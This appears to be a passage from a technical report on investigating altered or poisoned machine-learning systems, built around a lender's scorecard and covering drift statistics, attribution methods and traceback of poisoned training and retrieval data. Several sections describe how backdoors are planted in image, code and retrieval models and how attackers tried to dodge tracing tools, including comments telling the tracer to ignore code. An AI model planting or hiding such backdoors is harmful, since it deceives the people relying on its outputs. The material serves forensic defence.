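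A neural network is different. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so the same data can produce different models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the result of one training run as

f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ),

where S is the training data, ξ stands for the random choices, F is the average over many runs and ε is the error in this one. A single retrained model is one draw from many. If it approves an applicant whom the original model refused, the cause could be the missing data or a different ε.

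Testing the retrained model on more applicants doesn't solve this, because all of its decisions come from the same training run and their errors are correlated. One unusually lenient model could approve hundreds of extra applicants, which would make harmless data look like the cause.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines how the data changes the whole range of models that training could produce. Some examples alter that range drastically without necessarily moving the average. To measure such effects by retraining, the lender would have to train many models with the suspect data and many without. If 50% of the first group and 30% of the second refused an applicant, estimating the gap to within 5 points would again take 707 models in each group, this time with a complete training run for each model. Influence methods estimate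 the effect of removing data without this retraining, but *f-INE* (2025) found that their scores can also change with the random seed.

The lender may also want to know what its own model would have become without the suspect accounts, which an average over new models doesn't show. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) makes this possible by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so that only a change in the data can change the result. Each example has a weight, and setting that weight to zero removes the example while the others keep their places in the order. The lender could do this with the suspect accounts if it had saved the starting parameters and the order when it trained the original model.

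## Telling an attack from ordinary drift

Replay helps only if the organisation suspects something is wrong. At the end of week 20, the lender's staff can see that approvals have fallen from 60% to 54%, and the marketing campaign is a reasonable explanation. They won't look for an altered file until somebody doubts that the campaign accounts for the whole fall.

### Types of drift

Researchers define drift in terms of X, the inputs to a model, and Y, the outcome the model tries to predict. For the lender, X is an applicant's characteristics and Y is whether the applicant repays. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, distinguishes three types:

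- Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. The campaign might bring in more people who have just changed jobs, although such people repay as often as they ever did.
- Prior probability shift is a change in P(Y), the overall rate of each outcome. In a recession, a smaller share of borrowers repay.
- Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and outcomes. If a large local employer closes, ten years in the same job may no longer be the sign of a safe borrower.

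These types overlap, because the overall repayment rate is an average over every kind of applicant:

P(Y) = Σ P(Y|x) P(x).

The rate can change only if the mix of applicants changes, the relation changes, or both do.

The approval rate follows a different formula. Let f(x) be 1 if the system approves an applicant with characteristics x and 0 if it refuses. The approval rate is then

Σ f(x) P(x).

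The approval rate doesn't measure repayment. A recession would make the lender's approvals riskier, but it could lower an unchanged scorecard's approval rate only by changing who applied. So when the rate falls to 54%, either the applicants or the system has changed.

Ordinary engineering work, such as moving some requests to another server, also changes systems. An engineering change has a date, an author and usually a record, and the organisation can reverse it, which the lender cannot do with a recession. People still tend to call the result drift, because they see only a number that has moved for no obvious reason.

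An attacker can produce any of these changes too:

| What changes | Ordinary cause | Attack with a similar effect |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of applicants | A marketing campaign brings in weaker applicants | A fraud ring submits hundreds of invented applications |
| The relation between characteristics and repayment | A large employer closes | Members of the ring pose as safe borrowers and never repay |
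| The system | An engineer updates the scoring software | An insider edits the parameter file |

The speed of a change doesn't show whether it was an attack either. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, distinguish sudden drift from incremental drift, which passes through intermediate stages, and from gradual drift, in which the data alternate between the old pattern and the new one until the old one disappears. An edit to a file would normally look sudden, but an insider could take one point a week from renters. Ordinary drift could also be sudden, for example if a campaign changed the mix of applicants overnight.

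Lenders also have to wait a long time for repayment data. A borrower usually counts as having defaulted after missing three payments within 12 months, so the lender couldn't fully assess its week-20 loans until about week 72. Solozobov tested how much a monitor misses without outcome data, using about 590,000 online transactions. The monitor detected changes to the inputs in all five test periods, but it detected nothing in any of them when Solozobov instead relabelled frauds as legitimate until the recorded fraud rate was only 0.2%. The experiment used one dataset and artificial drift, but the relabelling result would hold anywhere, because a monitor that uses only inputs and the model's scores must give the same reading when neither has changed.

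### Measuring a change

Banks commonly watch for drift with the population stability index. The bank sorts its applicants into groups, such as score bands, and compares each group's present share with its share when the bank built the scorecard. If the old shares are q₁ to qₖ and the new ones are p₁ to pₖ,

PSI = (p₁ − q₁) ln(p₁/q₁) + … + (pₖ − qₖ) ln(pₖ/qₖ).

For the lender, with approved and refused applicants as the two groups,

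PSI = (0.54 − 0.60) ln(0.54/0.60) + (0.46 − 0.40) ln(0.46/0.40) = 0.0063 + 0.0084 ≈ 0.015.

The usual rule of thumb is that a change is too small to matter if the index is below 0.1 and large if it is above 0.25. Solozobov gives 0.2 as the typical threshold in financial services. The lender's approval rate would have to fall to about 44% before the index reached even 0.1.

A significance test gives the opposite impression. If the true approval rate were still 60%, the rate among 10,000 applicants would vary from week to week with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), or 0.49 percentage points. A fall of 6 points is about 12 standard errors, so chance can't explain it.

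The results differ because the index measures how big a change is, while the test measures how unlikely it would be by chance. With only 100 applicants a week, the same fall would be an unremarkable 1.2 standard errors, but the index would still be 0.015. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) concludes that both approaches have some merit and attract wide criticism. Rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, and samples as large as a bank's make significance tests hard to interpret.

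Neither number shows the cause. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that stability measures can't distinguish a real change in customers from a change in how the bank measures them. They give the example of a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a bad sign. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for marketing, every customer gains an enquiry and some look riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

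They also warn that changes can offset each other, so the lender's index could be zero even if the altered file had reversed hundreds of decisions in each direction.

The lender can learn more by calculating the index for both the applicants' raw characteristics and their scores. Only the scores depend on the parameter file, so if they had shifted while the characteristics stayed the same, the lender would know to look inside the system. In week 20 the campaign changed the characteristics as well, so this check wouldn't have exposed the file.

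### Splitting a change between causes

Once the lender has both files, it can separate the effect of the campaign from that of the alteration with four runs. It runs two sets of applications through each file, one from a normal week before the campaign and one from an affected week.

| | Old applicants | New applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approved file | 60% | 57% |
| Altered file | 58% | 54% |

The part of the 6-point fall that is due to the file depends on which change the lender makes first. If it changes the applicants first, the rate falls from 60% to 57%, and changing the file then lowers it to 54%, so each change accounts for 3 points. If it changes the file first, the rate falls from 60% to 58%, and changing the applicants then lowers it to 54%, so the file accounts for 2 points and the applicants for 4.

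The order matters because the two causes interact. The altered file causes a 2-point drop among the old applicants but a 3-point drop among the new ones, perhaps because the campaign brought in more renters and the file deducts points from renters.

A common solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the gains of a joint effort. It averages each cause's effect over all possible orders:

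- File: (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5 points
- Applicants: (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5 points

If all six weeks resembled this one, the lender would report that the file caused 1,200, 1,500 or 1,800 of the 3,600 lost approvals, depending on this choice. The average is a sensible way to divide the shortfall between the marketing department and whoever was in charge of the file. But a regulator who asks how much harm the alteration did needs the figure of 1,800, which comes from the 3-point drop in the approval rate among the people the altered file judged. It never judged the old applicants, so it harmed none of them.

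*Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) applies the same two-way average to a single case. Someone who applied before the campaign and again in week 22 could learn how much of the change in their score came from the file and how much from their own circumstances.

*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to any number of causes. The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which, and treats each variable's dependence on its direct causes as a separate mechanism. It then replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones in every possible combination and takes the Shapley average. This needs four calculations for two causes and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ten, although approximations exist.

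One test compared the incomes of men and women in 30,718 US census records from 1994. It used a graph in which education affects occupation, and both affect income. Nearly all of the gap in the share earning over $50,000 came from men and women with the same education having different occupations.

The method's result depends on the graph, which data alone often can't establish. Random variation between samples can also make a mechanism appear to have changed when it hasn't, so Budhathoki and colleagues first test whether each mechanism changed. They exclude adversarial changes because the method relies on the mechanisms being separate, and an attacker's changes needn't keep them separate.

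Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) use the same approach in *Why did the Model Fail?* to explain why a model has become less accurate. They took data from hospitals in the American Midwest and removed some older patients to create a known shift. They then trained a model on this data to predict deaths in intensive care and tested it in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the extra error to age. After they added more older patients to the training data, the gap in error between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

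Zhang and colleagues also show why an investigator can't identify what changed from the loss of accuracy alone. In one of their examples, X causes Y and the average of X changes. In another, Y causes X and the average of Y changes. The model's error rises by the same amount in both, so the investigator needs to know whether X causes Y or Y causes X before attributing the rise to a particular change.

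Later methods are designed to require less of this knowledge. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) presents a method that works without a full causal graph. In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025) look for the few characteristics whose relation to the outcome has changed.

*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) deals with a case very close to the lender's. The method, developed at J.P. Morgan, attributes a change in a loan model's average prediction to changes in particular groups, such as the share of working people who earn less than $50,000. In tests on 250 shifts between US states and years, it left on average less than 6% of the change unexplained for every type of model.

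However, Bewley and colleagues assume that the model has stayed the same. If the lender used their method on the altered file, it would compare 58% with 54% and attribute the whole 4-point drop to the applicants. The lender could still notice a problem, because its records show that it approved 60% of the old applicants, not 58%. This means it can't have used the current file to judge them.

### Whether statistics alone can identify an attack

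All of these methods look for the part that changed. None shows whether anyone meant harm, and there is a simple argument that no statistical method could do so reliably:

1. A statistical test uses only the system's data, meaning its inputs, its decisions and, eventually, the outcomes.
2. An attacker can make a change that produces the same data as an innocent change.
3. A test that receives the same data gives the same result.
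4. So no statistical test can distinguish every attack from every innocent change.

The second premise is the one to question, though it is plainly true in some cases. If an insider raised the cut-off by 10 points without permission, the resulting files and decisions would be identical to those produced if the credit committee had approved the same rise. The only difference is whether the committee agreed, and the data don't record that.

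*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) concludes that nobody can distinguish a trigger planted by an attacker from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. The researchers pasted hats onto some of the cats in a set of training images. The pictures looked plausible and the labels were still correct, but the model learned to associate hats with cats. An attacker could then put a hat on a different animal and have the model call it a cat. They also found that untampered data can contain natural triggers. With a standard image collection, an attacker could make a model label other pictures "tennis ball" by adding a small tennis ball to them.

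*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one but responds differently to inputs made with a secret key.

Still, the argument shows only that some attacks will escape. Attackers may not know what ordinary drift looks like, or may be unable to imitate it and still get what they want. Korycki and Krawczyk rely on this, assuming that ordinary drift becomes steadily more common in the data, while an attack comes and goes and makes up a small share. Their detector is a neural network that learns what recent data look like and gives less weight to examples that don't fit.

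They tested it on 12 streams of data in which a classifier keeps learning from new examples. In one experiment they mislabelled a random 5% to 25% of the examples. In another they inserted up to 100 batches of 250 invented examples, each batch forming a consistent false pattern. Classifiers paired with five established drift detectors often approached random guessing as the share of wrong labels grew, and did worse than random guessing when there were enough false patterns. The classifier paired with the new detector showed no sharp decline in the first experiment, even with 25% of the labels wrong.

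This is good evidence that a detector can resist crude poisoning. But random label changes resemble noise more than a planned attack, and the experiments didn't include an attacker who knew how the detector worked and introduced false examples slowly enough to pass for drift. The assumption about small shares also fails for the lender, because the altered file processed every application.

Ordinary drift alarms are poor evidence of an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning attacks on systems that protect networks of connected devices, compared when such alarms went off with when the researchers had changed labels, and found no clear overlap. It warns against treating detected drift as conclusive proof of poisoning.

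A better reply to the argument is that a targeted attack's effect should be concentrated on its target. Someone who wants loans for particular people, for example, must get those people approved. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly assume that a planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, meaning the one for which each extra example changes the model most. They reason that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one. Their method, which relies on this assumption, detected a range of standard backdoor attacks.

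Suppose an insider at the lender gives extra points to the staff of one small company, 40 of whom apply in a week. The lender would normally approve 24 of them, but now it approves 38. This raises the overall approval rate by 0.14 points, far too little to notice. Among the company's applicants, though, 38 or more approvals would occur by chance only about once in two million weeks.

An insider who changed fewer decisions would be harder to catch. If the lender approved 30 of the 40 instead of the expected 24, the probability of at least that many approvals arising by chance would be 3.5%. An investigator who checked 250 groups of this size would expect about nine such results even without an attack.

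Concentrated effects can also have innocent causes. A marketing offer to one company's staff could bring in unusually strong applicants from that company, and a software fault may affect only people whose records come from one credit bureau. Some attackers also don't need to benefit anyone. An insider who only wants to do damage, as in the sabotage of model training at ByteDance, can spread the harm thinly. Concentrated effects are a good reason to investigate, but their absence doesn't rule out an attack.

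### Evidence about people

Evidence that distinguishes an attack from an accident has to be more likely under one than the other. Bayes' rule expresses this as

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | innocent cause).

If an insider could have produced the fall to 54% as easily as an engineer's mistake, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The lender needs evidence that gives a fraction far from 1, and most of that evidence is about people.

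Investigators can start by looking for an approval. If the parameter file changed without a change request, the change was unauthorised and counts as a compromise, even if the person who made it meant well. It may not be an attack, because engineers sometimes fix an urgent problem and forget to file the request.

Access records come next, and may show which account made the edit, from which machine, and whether the account's owner had any reason to be working on the file. Signs of concealment also matter, such as missing log entries or an approved file that someone put back on the disk while the altered one stayed in memory. An honest engineer might hide a mistake out of embarrassment, so concealment is stronger evidence of an attack if it began with the edit than if it began after people started asking questions.

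The lender should also find out who benefited from the change. In the affected week, the altered file approved 200 people whom the approved version would have refused. The lender can check whether these people share addresses, employers or bank accounts, and whether any of them is connected to someone who could edit the file.

Some invented figures show how much each kind of evidence could contribute. Suppose one in 20 unexplained changes at the lender is an attack, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 19. Suppose also that attackers never file a change request, and that honest engineers forget to file one 20% of the time. A missing request then multiplies the odds by 5 and raises the probability of an attack from 5% to 21%. Now suppose 30% of attacks benefit somebody with a traceable connection to the person who made the change, and 0.1% of honest changes do so by coincidence. If the two pieces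 of evidence are independent, finding a connection multiplies the odds by 300 and raises the probability to 99%. Finding none lowers it only from 21% to 16%, because most attacks wouldn't leave a connection to find.

### Two innocent cases at Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, has published two detailed accounts of faults that were hard to diagnose even though nobody had attacked anything. The first, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, appeared in September 2025. Users had begun to complain in early August that answers were getting worse. The company eventually found three separate faults, whose effects overlapped:

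| Began | Fault | Requests affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | From 4 September |
| 25 August | A wrong setting made unlikely words too likely, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers | Some requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and to Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
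| 25 or 26 August | New code exposed a compiler fault that could discard the likeliest next word | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, and possibly to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

A fourth change made the first fault worse. On 29 August, engineers adjusted how they spread requests across servers, which happened to send more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to such a routine adjustment.

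The same fault at the lender would have been almost invisible at first. If a rented model had mishandled 0.8% of a week's 10,000 applications and refused them all, the lender would have lost about 48 approvals. Its approval rate would have fallen by about half a percentage point, which is roughly one standard error. If the model had mishandled 16% of applications, the lender would have lost 960 approvals, and the rate would have fallen by almost 10 points.

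The faults also affected people unevenly. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some users saw no problem, while others fared much worse because follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. An investigator who took concentrated harm as a sign of an attack could have mistaken these faults for one.

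Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The company also admitted relying too much on noisy evaluations. The compiler fault was especially hard to find because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault behaved differently when engineers switched on their debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault until August, when engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

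Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce. The lender would face the same problem if it restricted access to old applications, because the people best able to find a fault might not be allowed to see the decisions it had affected.

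The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, followed in April 2026. This time the model weights hadn't changed, and neither had the service through which other companies use them. The causes were three changes to Anthropic's own products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
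- On 26 March, it began to delete the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the model kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short, and removed it on 20 April.

Anthropic did not say what share of traffic each of these changes affected. Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The first was a deliberate choice that the company later called the wrong tradeoff, so searching only for bugs wouldn't have found it.

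The company's own staff and evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found its effect by removing lines from the system prompt and running a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic says the instruction caused the harm in combination with other prompt changes. The lender's file had a similar effect. It reduced approvals more among the new applicants than among the old, so a test on the old applicants alone would have understated the harm.

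Some users suspected Anthropic of hiding its motive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes one who thought the company wanted to save money on idle sessions and was using reduced delays as an excuse. It also describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first towards editing first and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings closely match the causes Anthropic gave. Users could tell from the session files that the agent's behaviour had changed, but they had to rely on Anthropic's explanation of why.

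## Tracing a bad decision back to its source

To explain a bad decision without relying on the operator's account, an investigator has to trace it to the part of the system that caused it. Staeves and colleagues listed questions that such an investigation might raise and rated how well investigators can answer them with existing forensic techniques. Established techniques can show whether someone replaced a model during deployment, but no technique can yet show how altered data or training settings affected a model.

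Their classification pairs each question with the evidence that could help answer it. Each pair gets one rating for obtaining the evidence and another for analysing it. These are some of the pairs:

| Question | Evidence | Techniques for obtaining it | Techniques for analysing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone replace the model during deployment? | Deployment pipeline, hosting agreements, packaged software | Established | Established |
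| When did the abnormal behaviour begin? | Test and audit results, user feedback, backups | Established | Established |
| What did the system do? | Outputs, tool calls, logs | Established | Established |
| Did someone alter the training data? | Prepared and half-prepared data, processing pipeline | Established | Need adapting |
| What effect did the data have on the model? | The same data | Not applicable, since investigators already have it | New ones needed |
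| Did someone change the training settings, and with what effect? | Settings, training metrics, saved checkpoints | Established | New ones needed |
| Which user input led to an action? | Inputs, outputs, tool calls, logs | Established | New ones needed |

The lender's altered parameter file is a replacement, so ordinary techniques should be enough. The fraud ring's relabelling of defaulters in the lender's sample of past accounts is harder to trace, because the lender would have to find the altered records and then show how they affected the scorecard.

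Staeves and colleagues give several reasons for the low ratings. Training sets are too big for anyone to read, and automated tools for spotting odd records are still too unreliable. Developers choose training settings largely by trying several and keeping the best, so an unusual setting is weak evidence of anyone's intentions. Methods for explaining a model's outputs have an unknown amount of uncertainty, so their results are hard to defend in court.

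They therefore advise investigators to start with ordinary documents, test results and version histories, and to examine the model only as a last resort. When they applied their catalogue to the US investigation of a crash involving an Uber self-driving car, most of the 30 items of AI-related evidence were policies, procedures and similar documents. They based the ratings on their own judgement and expect the ratings to change. The ratings also look pessimistic compared with research that reports tracing poisoned training data with more than 98% precision.

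### From a wrong answer to the training data

Traceback means working back from a bad output to the training examples, documents or instructions that caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, presented the first method for tracing a neural network's wrong answer to poisoned training data. The investigator needs the model, all its training data and one wrong answer that the attack produced. Poisoning usually works through many examples together, each with a small effect, so the method searches for a guilty group:

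1. For each training example, calculate how the parameters in the model's last layer would start to move if the model were made to forget that example.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters, so that those with similar effects end up together.
3. Adjust the model to forget one cluster while keeping what it learned from the rest. This is called unlearning, and it is much cheaper than retraining.
4. If the model is still at least as confident in the wrong answer, clear that cluster and set it aside.
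5. Split the remaining examples again, and stop when no further cluster can be cleared.

The test in step 4 uses the loss ℓ, which is low when the model is confident in an answer. If F is the original model, F⁻ is the model after forgetting a cluster, x is the input and y is the wrong answer, the cluster is innocent if

ℓ(F⁻(x), y) ≤ ℓ(F(x), y).

In one experiment, the initial average loss was 0.09, or about 91% confidence in the wrong answer. Forgetting an unpoisoned cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, or 98% confidence, while forgetting the poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91, or 0.1% confidence.

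Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong answers for each. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged.

| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square added to mislabelled pictures | 50,000 small pictures | 99.5% | 98.9% |
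| The same | 1.3 million photographs | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Specially designed trigger on mislabelled faces | 2.6 million faces | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Real glasses worn in mislabelled photographs | 762 faces | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Slight changes to correctly labelled pictures (two attacks, each on two datasets) | The two picture collections above | 98.4–99.7% | 96.8–97.9% |
| Altered features in correctly labelled software | 600,000 programs, some of them malware | 99.2% | 98.2% |

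In the first row a tenth of the pictures were poisoned, so at 99.5% precision the method wrongly flagged about 25 clean pictures along with nearly 5,000 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples it missed tended to be the least important. In the test with glasses, removing the missed photographs reduced the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned photographs chosen at random.

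Attackers who knew how the method worked could do little to evade it without weakening their attack. Some disguised the poisoned examples as clean ones, split them into two groups, or combined two triggers. Others added harmless "helper" examples to blur the boundary between clean and poisoned data. Adding 10,000 helpers to the large set of faces lowered precision to 94.1% but also cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%, and with 15,000 the attack stopped working.

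These results conflict with the low ratings less than they seem to. Shan and colleagues start from an output they already know is bad and look for its cause, whereas Staeves and colleagues also ask what effect a given set of data will have. Nearly all the experiments also involved images.

The lender could run this kind of search without approximations, because retraining its scorecard takes little computation and is repeatable. It could leave out one occupation, branch or data supplier at a time and check whether a member of the fraud ring still gets a loan.

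### Influence functions

An older approach gives every training example its own score. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a particular decision t would change if the developer removed one training example z and retrained:

change in loss on t ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here n is the number of training examples. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which describes how that example affects the parameters, and ∇L(t) is the gradient of the loss on the decision t. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and measures how strongly the whole training set constrains the parameters. If t is a wrong approval, labelled "approve", a large positive result means removing z would make the approval less likely.

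The formula assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss, and that the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction around that point, so that H has an inverse. It also assumes that removing the example moves the parameters only slightly. Logistic regression normally meets the first two conditions, but large neural networks generally don't.

A very simple model illustrates the last assumption. Suppose the lender estimates the default rate for one occupation from 100 past accounts, 10 of them recorded as defaults, so its estimate is 10%. With squared error as the loss, the same approximation predicts that removing one good payer would raise the estimate by 0.1 percentage points. The exact increase is 10/99 − 10/100, or about 0.101 points, so the approximation is very close.

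Now suppose the fraud ring had relabelled 50 defaulters as good payers. Adding up the 50 small effects predicts that removing those records would raise the estimate to 15%, but it would actually rise to 10/50, or 20%. The scores also can't identify the false records. All 90 recorded good payers are identical in this model, so the 40 genuine ones get the same score as the 50 false ones.

Correcting the false records would also give a different result from removing them, because with the right labels the default rate would be 60%. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) examines how the choice between such comparisons affects attribution. One of its tests mixes 4,000 clean examples with 500 poisoned ones and 500 harmless ones that also contain the trigger. An investigator who only searched for the trigger would flag 1,000 records, half of them wrongly.

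Shan and colleagues tried the influence function that Koh and Liang published in 2017. Its precision and recall were below 69% against the yellow-square attack on small pictures. It hadn't finished processing the 1.3 million photographs after 15 days on four graphics chips, while Shan's method took under two and a half hours on one chip.

Newer methods do better in some settings. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of 5,000 instructions used to fine-tune language models by adding the trigger "TY" and changing the sentiment of the replies. Methods that compare gradients did consistently badly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. RepT, which uses the model's internal representations of the text, identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

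But scoring examples one at a time may be flawed in principle. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor by itself, yet create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature should set off the bad behaviour, and the clean ones help the model identify the trigger. An investigator who tested only the suspect examples could therefore conclude that they were harmless.

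### Backdoored code completions

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) applies traceback to models that suggest the next lines of a program. In the attack it studies, an attacker puts insecure code into public repositories, a company fine-tunes its model on them, and the model then suggests the insecure code whenever a programmer's file contains a trigger. The investigator has the training files and one bad suggestion, but no record of the gradients from training and no information about the attack.

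Their method, CodeTracer, works in three stages. A language model first reads the bad suggestion and writes a "fingerprint" describing the insecure behaviour and the ways an attacker might disguise it. CodeTracer then divides every training file into functions and picks out the 500 files containing the code most similar to the suggestion. Finally, the language model checks each of these files against the fingerprint for the same insecure behaviour.

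The researchers fine-tuned a model called CodeGen on 80,000 clean Python files and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for one attack that makes seven variants of each file. They tested eight attacks, each with three kinds of insecure code: web templates that can run an intruder's code, connections that skip a security check, and servers open to every network. For each backdoored model they collected 100 bad suggestions.

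CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any of the 24 combinations. The ten other forensic methods the researchers tried missed between 17% and 100%. The attacks succeeded on 17% to 89% of the prompts they targeted before the researchers removed the files CodeTracer had flagged, and on no more than 3% afterwards. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

It also remained effective against attackers who knew the method. Padding the malicious functions with irrelevant code raised the share of missed files to 5%, and adding comments that told the language model to ignore the nearby code raised it to 2%. With 8 million clean files instead of 80,000, the method still missed no more than 2%.

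The comparison with other methods is less impressive than it looks, because several were built for different jobs. Three were designed to find the agent responsible for a failed task, and others to trace an answer to documents the model had just read. Shan and colleagues' method was designed for poisoned training data, but it missed 17% to 89% of the poisoned files. Gao and colleagues explain that the attackers had made the malicious code look normal, so it didn't form a separate cluster. The poisoned files were also only 0.025% of the total, compared with 10% of the pictures in the yellow-square attack.

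CodeTracer also wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files, a false positive rate that rounds to 0.00. But where only 20 files were poisoned, between 56% and 78% of the files it flagged were clean.

CodeTracer looks for similar behaviour and doesn't test whether a particular file affected the model. If a programmer had innocently written the same insecure code, it would match the fingerprint too. Successful attacks fell after the flagged files were removed, which is good evidence that the group contained the cause but doesn't show that any particular file contributed.

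### Documents and injected instructions

When a system retrieves documents, a bad decision may come from a document the model read just before it answered. The investigator then has only a few documents to test, and can do so by rerunning the request. ContextCite, one of the methods that Gao and colleagues describe, reruns a request with random selections of the documents and records how the probability of the original answer changes. It then fits a simple formula that gives each document a score.

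Suppose someone has put the same wrong minimum income on two pages of the lender's retrieval store, and a language model refuses an applicant 90% of the time if it is given either page and 20% of the time if it is given neither. Removing one page at a time leaves the refusal rate at 90%, so neither page would appear to have any effect. If pages are instead selected at random, the other page is missing half the time. The average refusal rate without the first page is then (90% + 20%)/2 = 55%, compared with 90% when it is present. Each page therefore scores 35 percentage points.

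A high score doesn't mean a document is wrong. The correct page on minimum income would also score highly if it caused a refusal, so the lender would still need to compare high-scoring documents with its approved snapshot.

Other methods try to identify the poisoned text directly. RAGForensics uses a language model to identify which of the most relevant documents caused the bad answer, removes those, and repeats until only harmless ones remain. RAGOrigin, the method in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), scores each passage on how it affects both the search and the answer, then separates the passages with suspicious scores from the rest.

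*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents TRACE, which measures the influence of individual tokens. TRACE detected over 90% of attacks on nearly every model when tuned to catch as many as possible, and kept false alarms below 10% when tuned to avoid them. A balanced setting detected over 80% of attacks. Overall accuracy was about 90% on two sets of questions and over 70% on a harder one.

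These rates would be hard for the lender to use by themselves. Suppose 1% of a week's 4,600 refusals, or 46, came from poisoned pages, and that a tool detected 80% of those with a 10% false alarm rate. It would correctly flag about 37 refusals and wrongly flag about 455. The tool is more useful once the lender has reason to suspect a particular group of refusals.

Some poisoned text also leaves no clear result to trace. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tested six language models against five families of attack. Several openly available models often repeated the planted answer, which an investigator could then trace to its source, but gpt-5-mini mostly declined to answer. One of the two document collections often led models to give confused answers that matched no single planted text. If the lender's model sent an applicant for manual review because it had retrieved conflicting pages, the applicant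 would be delayed, but an investigator would have no planted answer to trace.

*Needle-in-RAG* aims to trace an answer to the exact characters responsible, which is the precision an investigator needs to isolate an injected instruction. If an applicant has hidden a sentence in a bank statement, removing the whole statement also removes the genuine figures, and their absence could change the rating. The lender should remove only the hidden sentence and replay the application. TracLLM and AttnTrace narrow the search when the model has read a very long text. TracLLM tests progressively smaller parts of the text, while AttnTrace uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how much it drew on each part.

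### Which agent went wrong

If several agents handle an application, the investigator may have the whole transcript and still not know which step caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines failure attribution as finding the earliest step whose error made the system fail. Step accuracy is the share of failures for which a method finds that step. Agent accuracy is the share for which it names the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step.

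*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes Who&When, a common test set of 184 failed runs, each with the decisive step marked. Gao and colleagues reran two standard methods on it. A language model that read the whole transcript at once named the right agent 54% of the time, and one that repeatedly halved the transcript to narrow down the error did so 45% of the time. At the better rate, an organisation investigating 100 failures would blame the wrong agent in about 46 of them.

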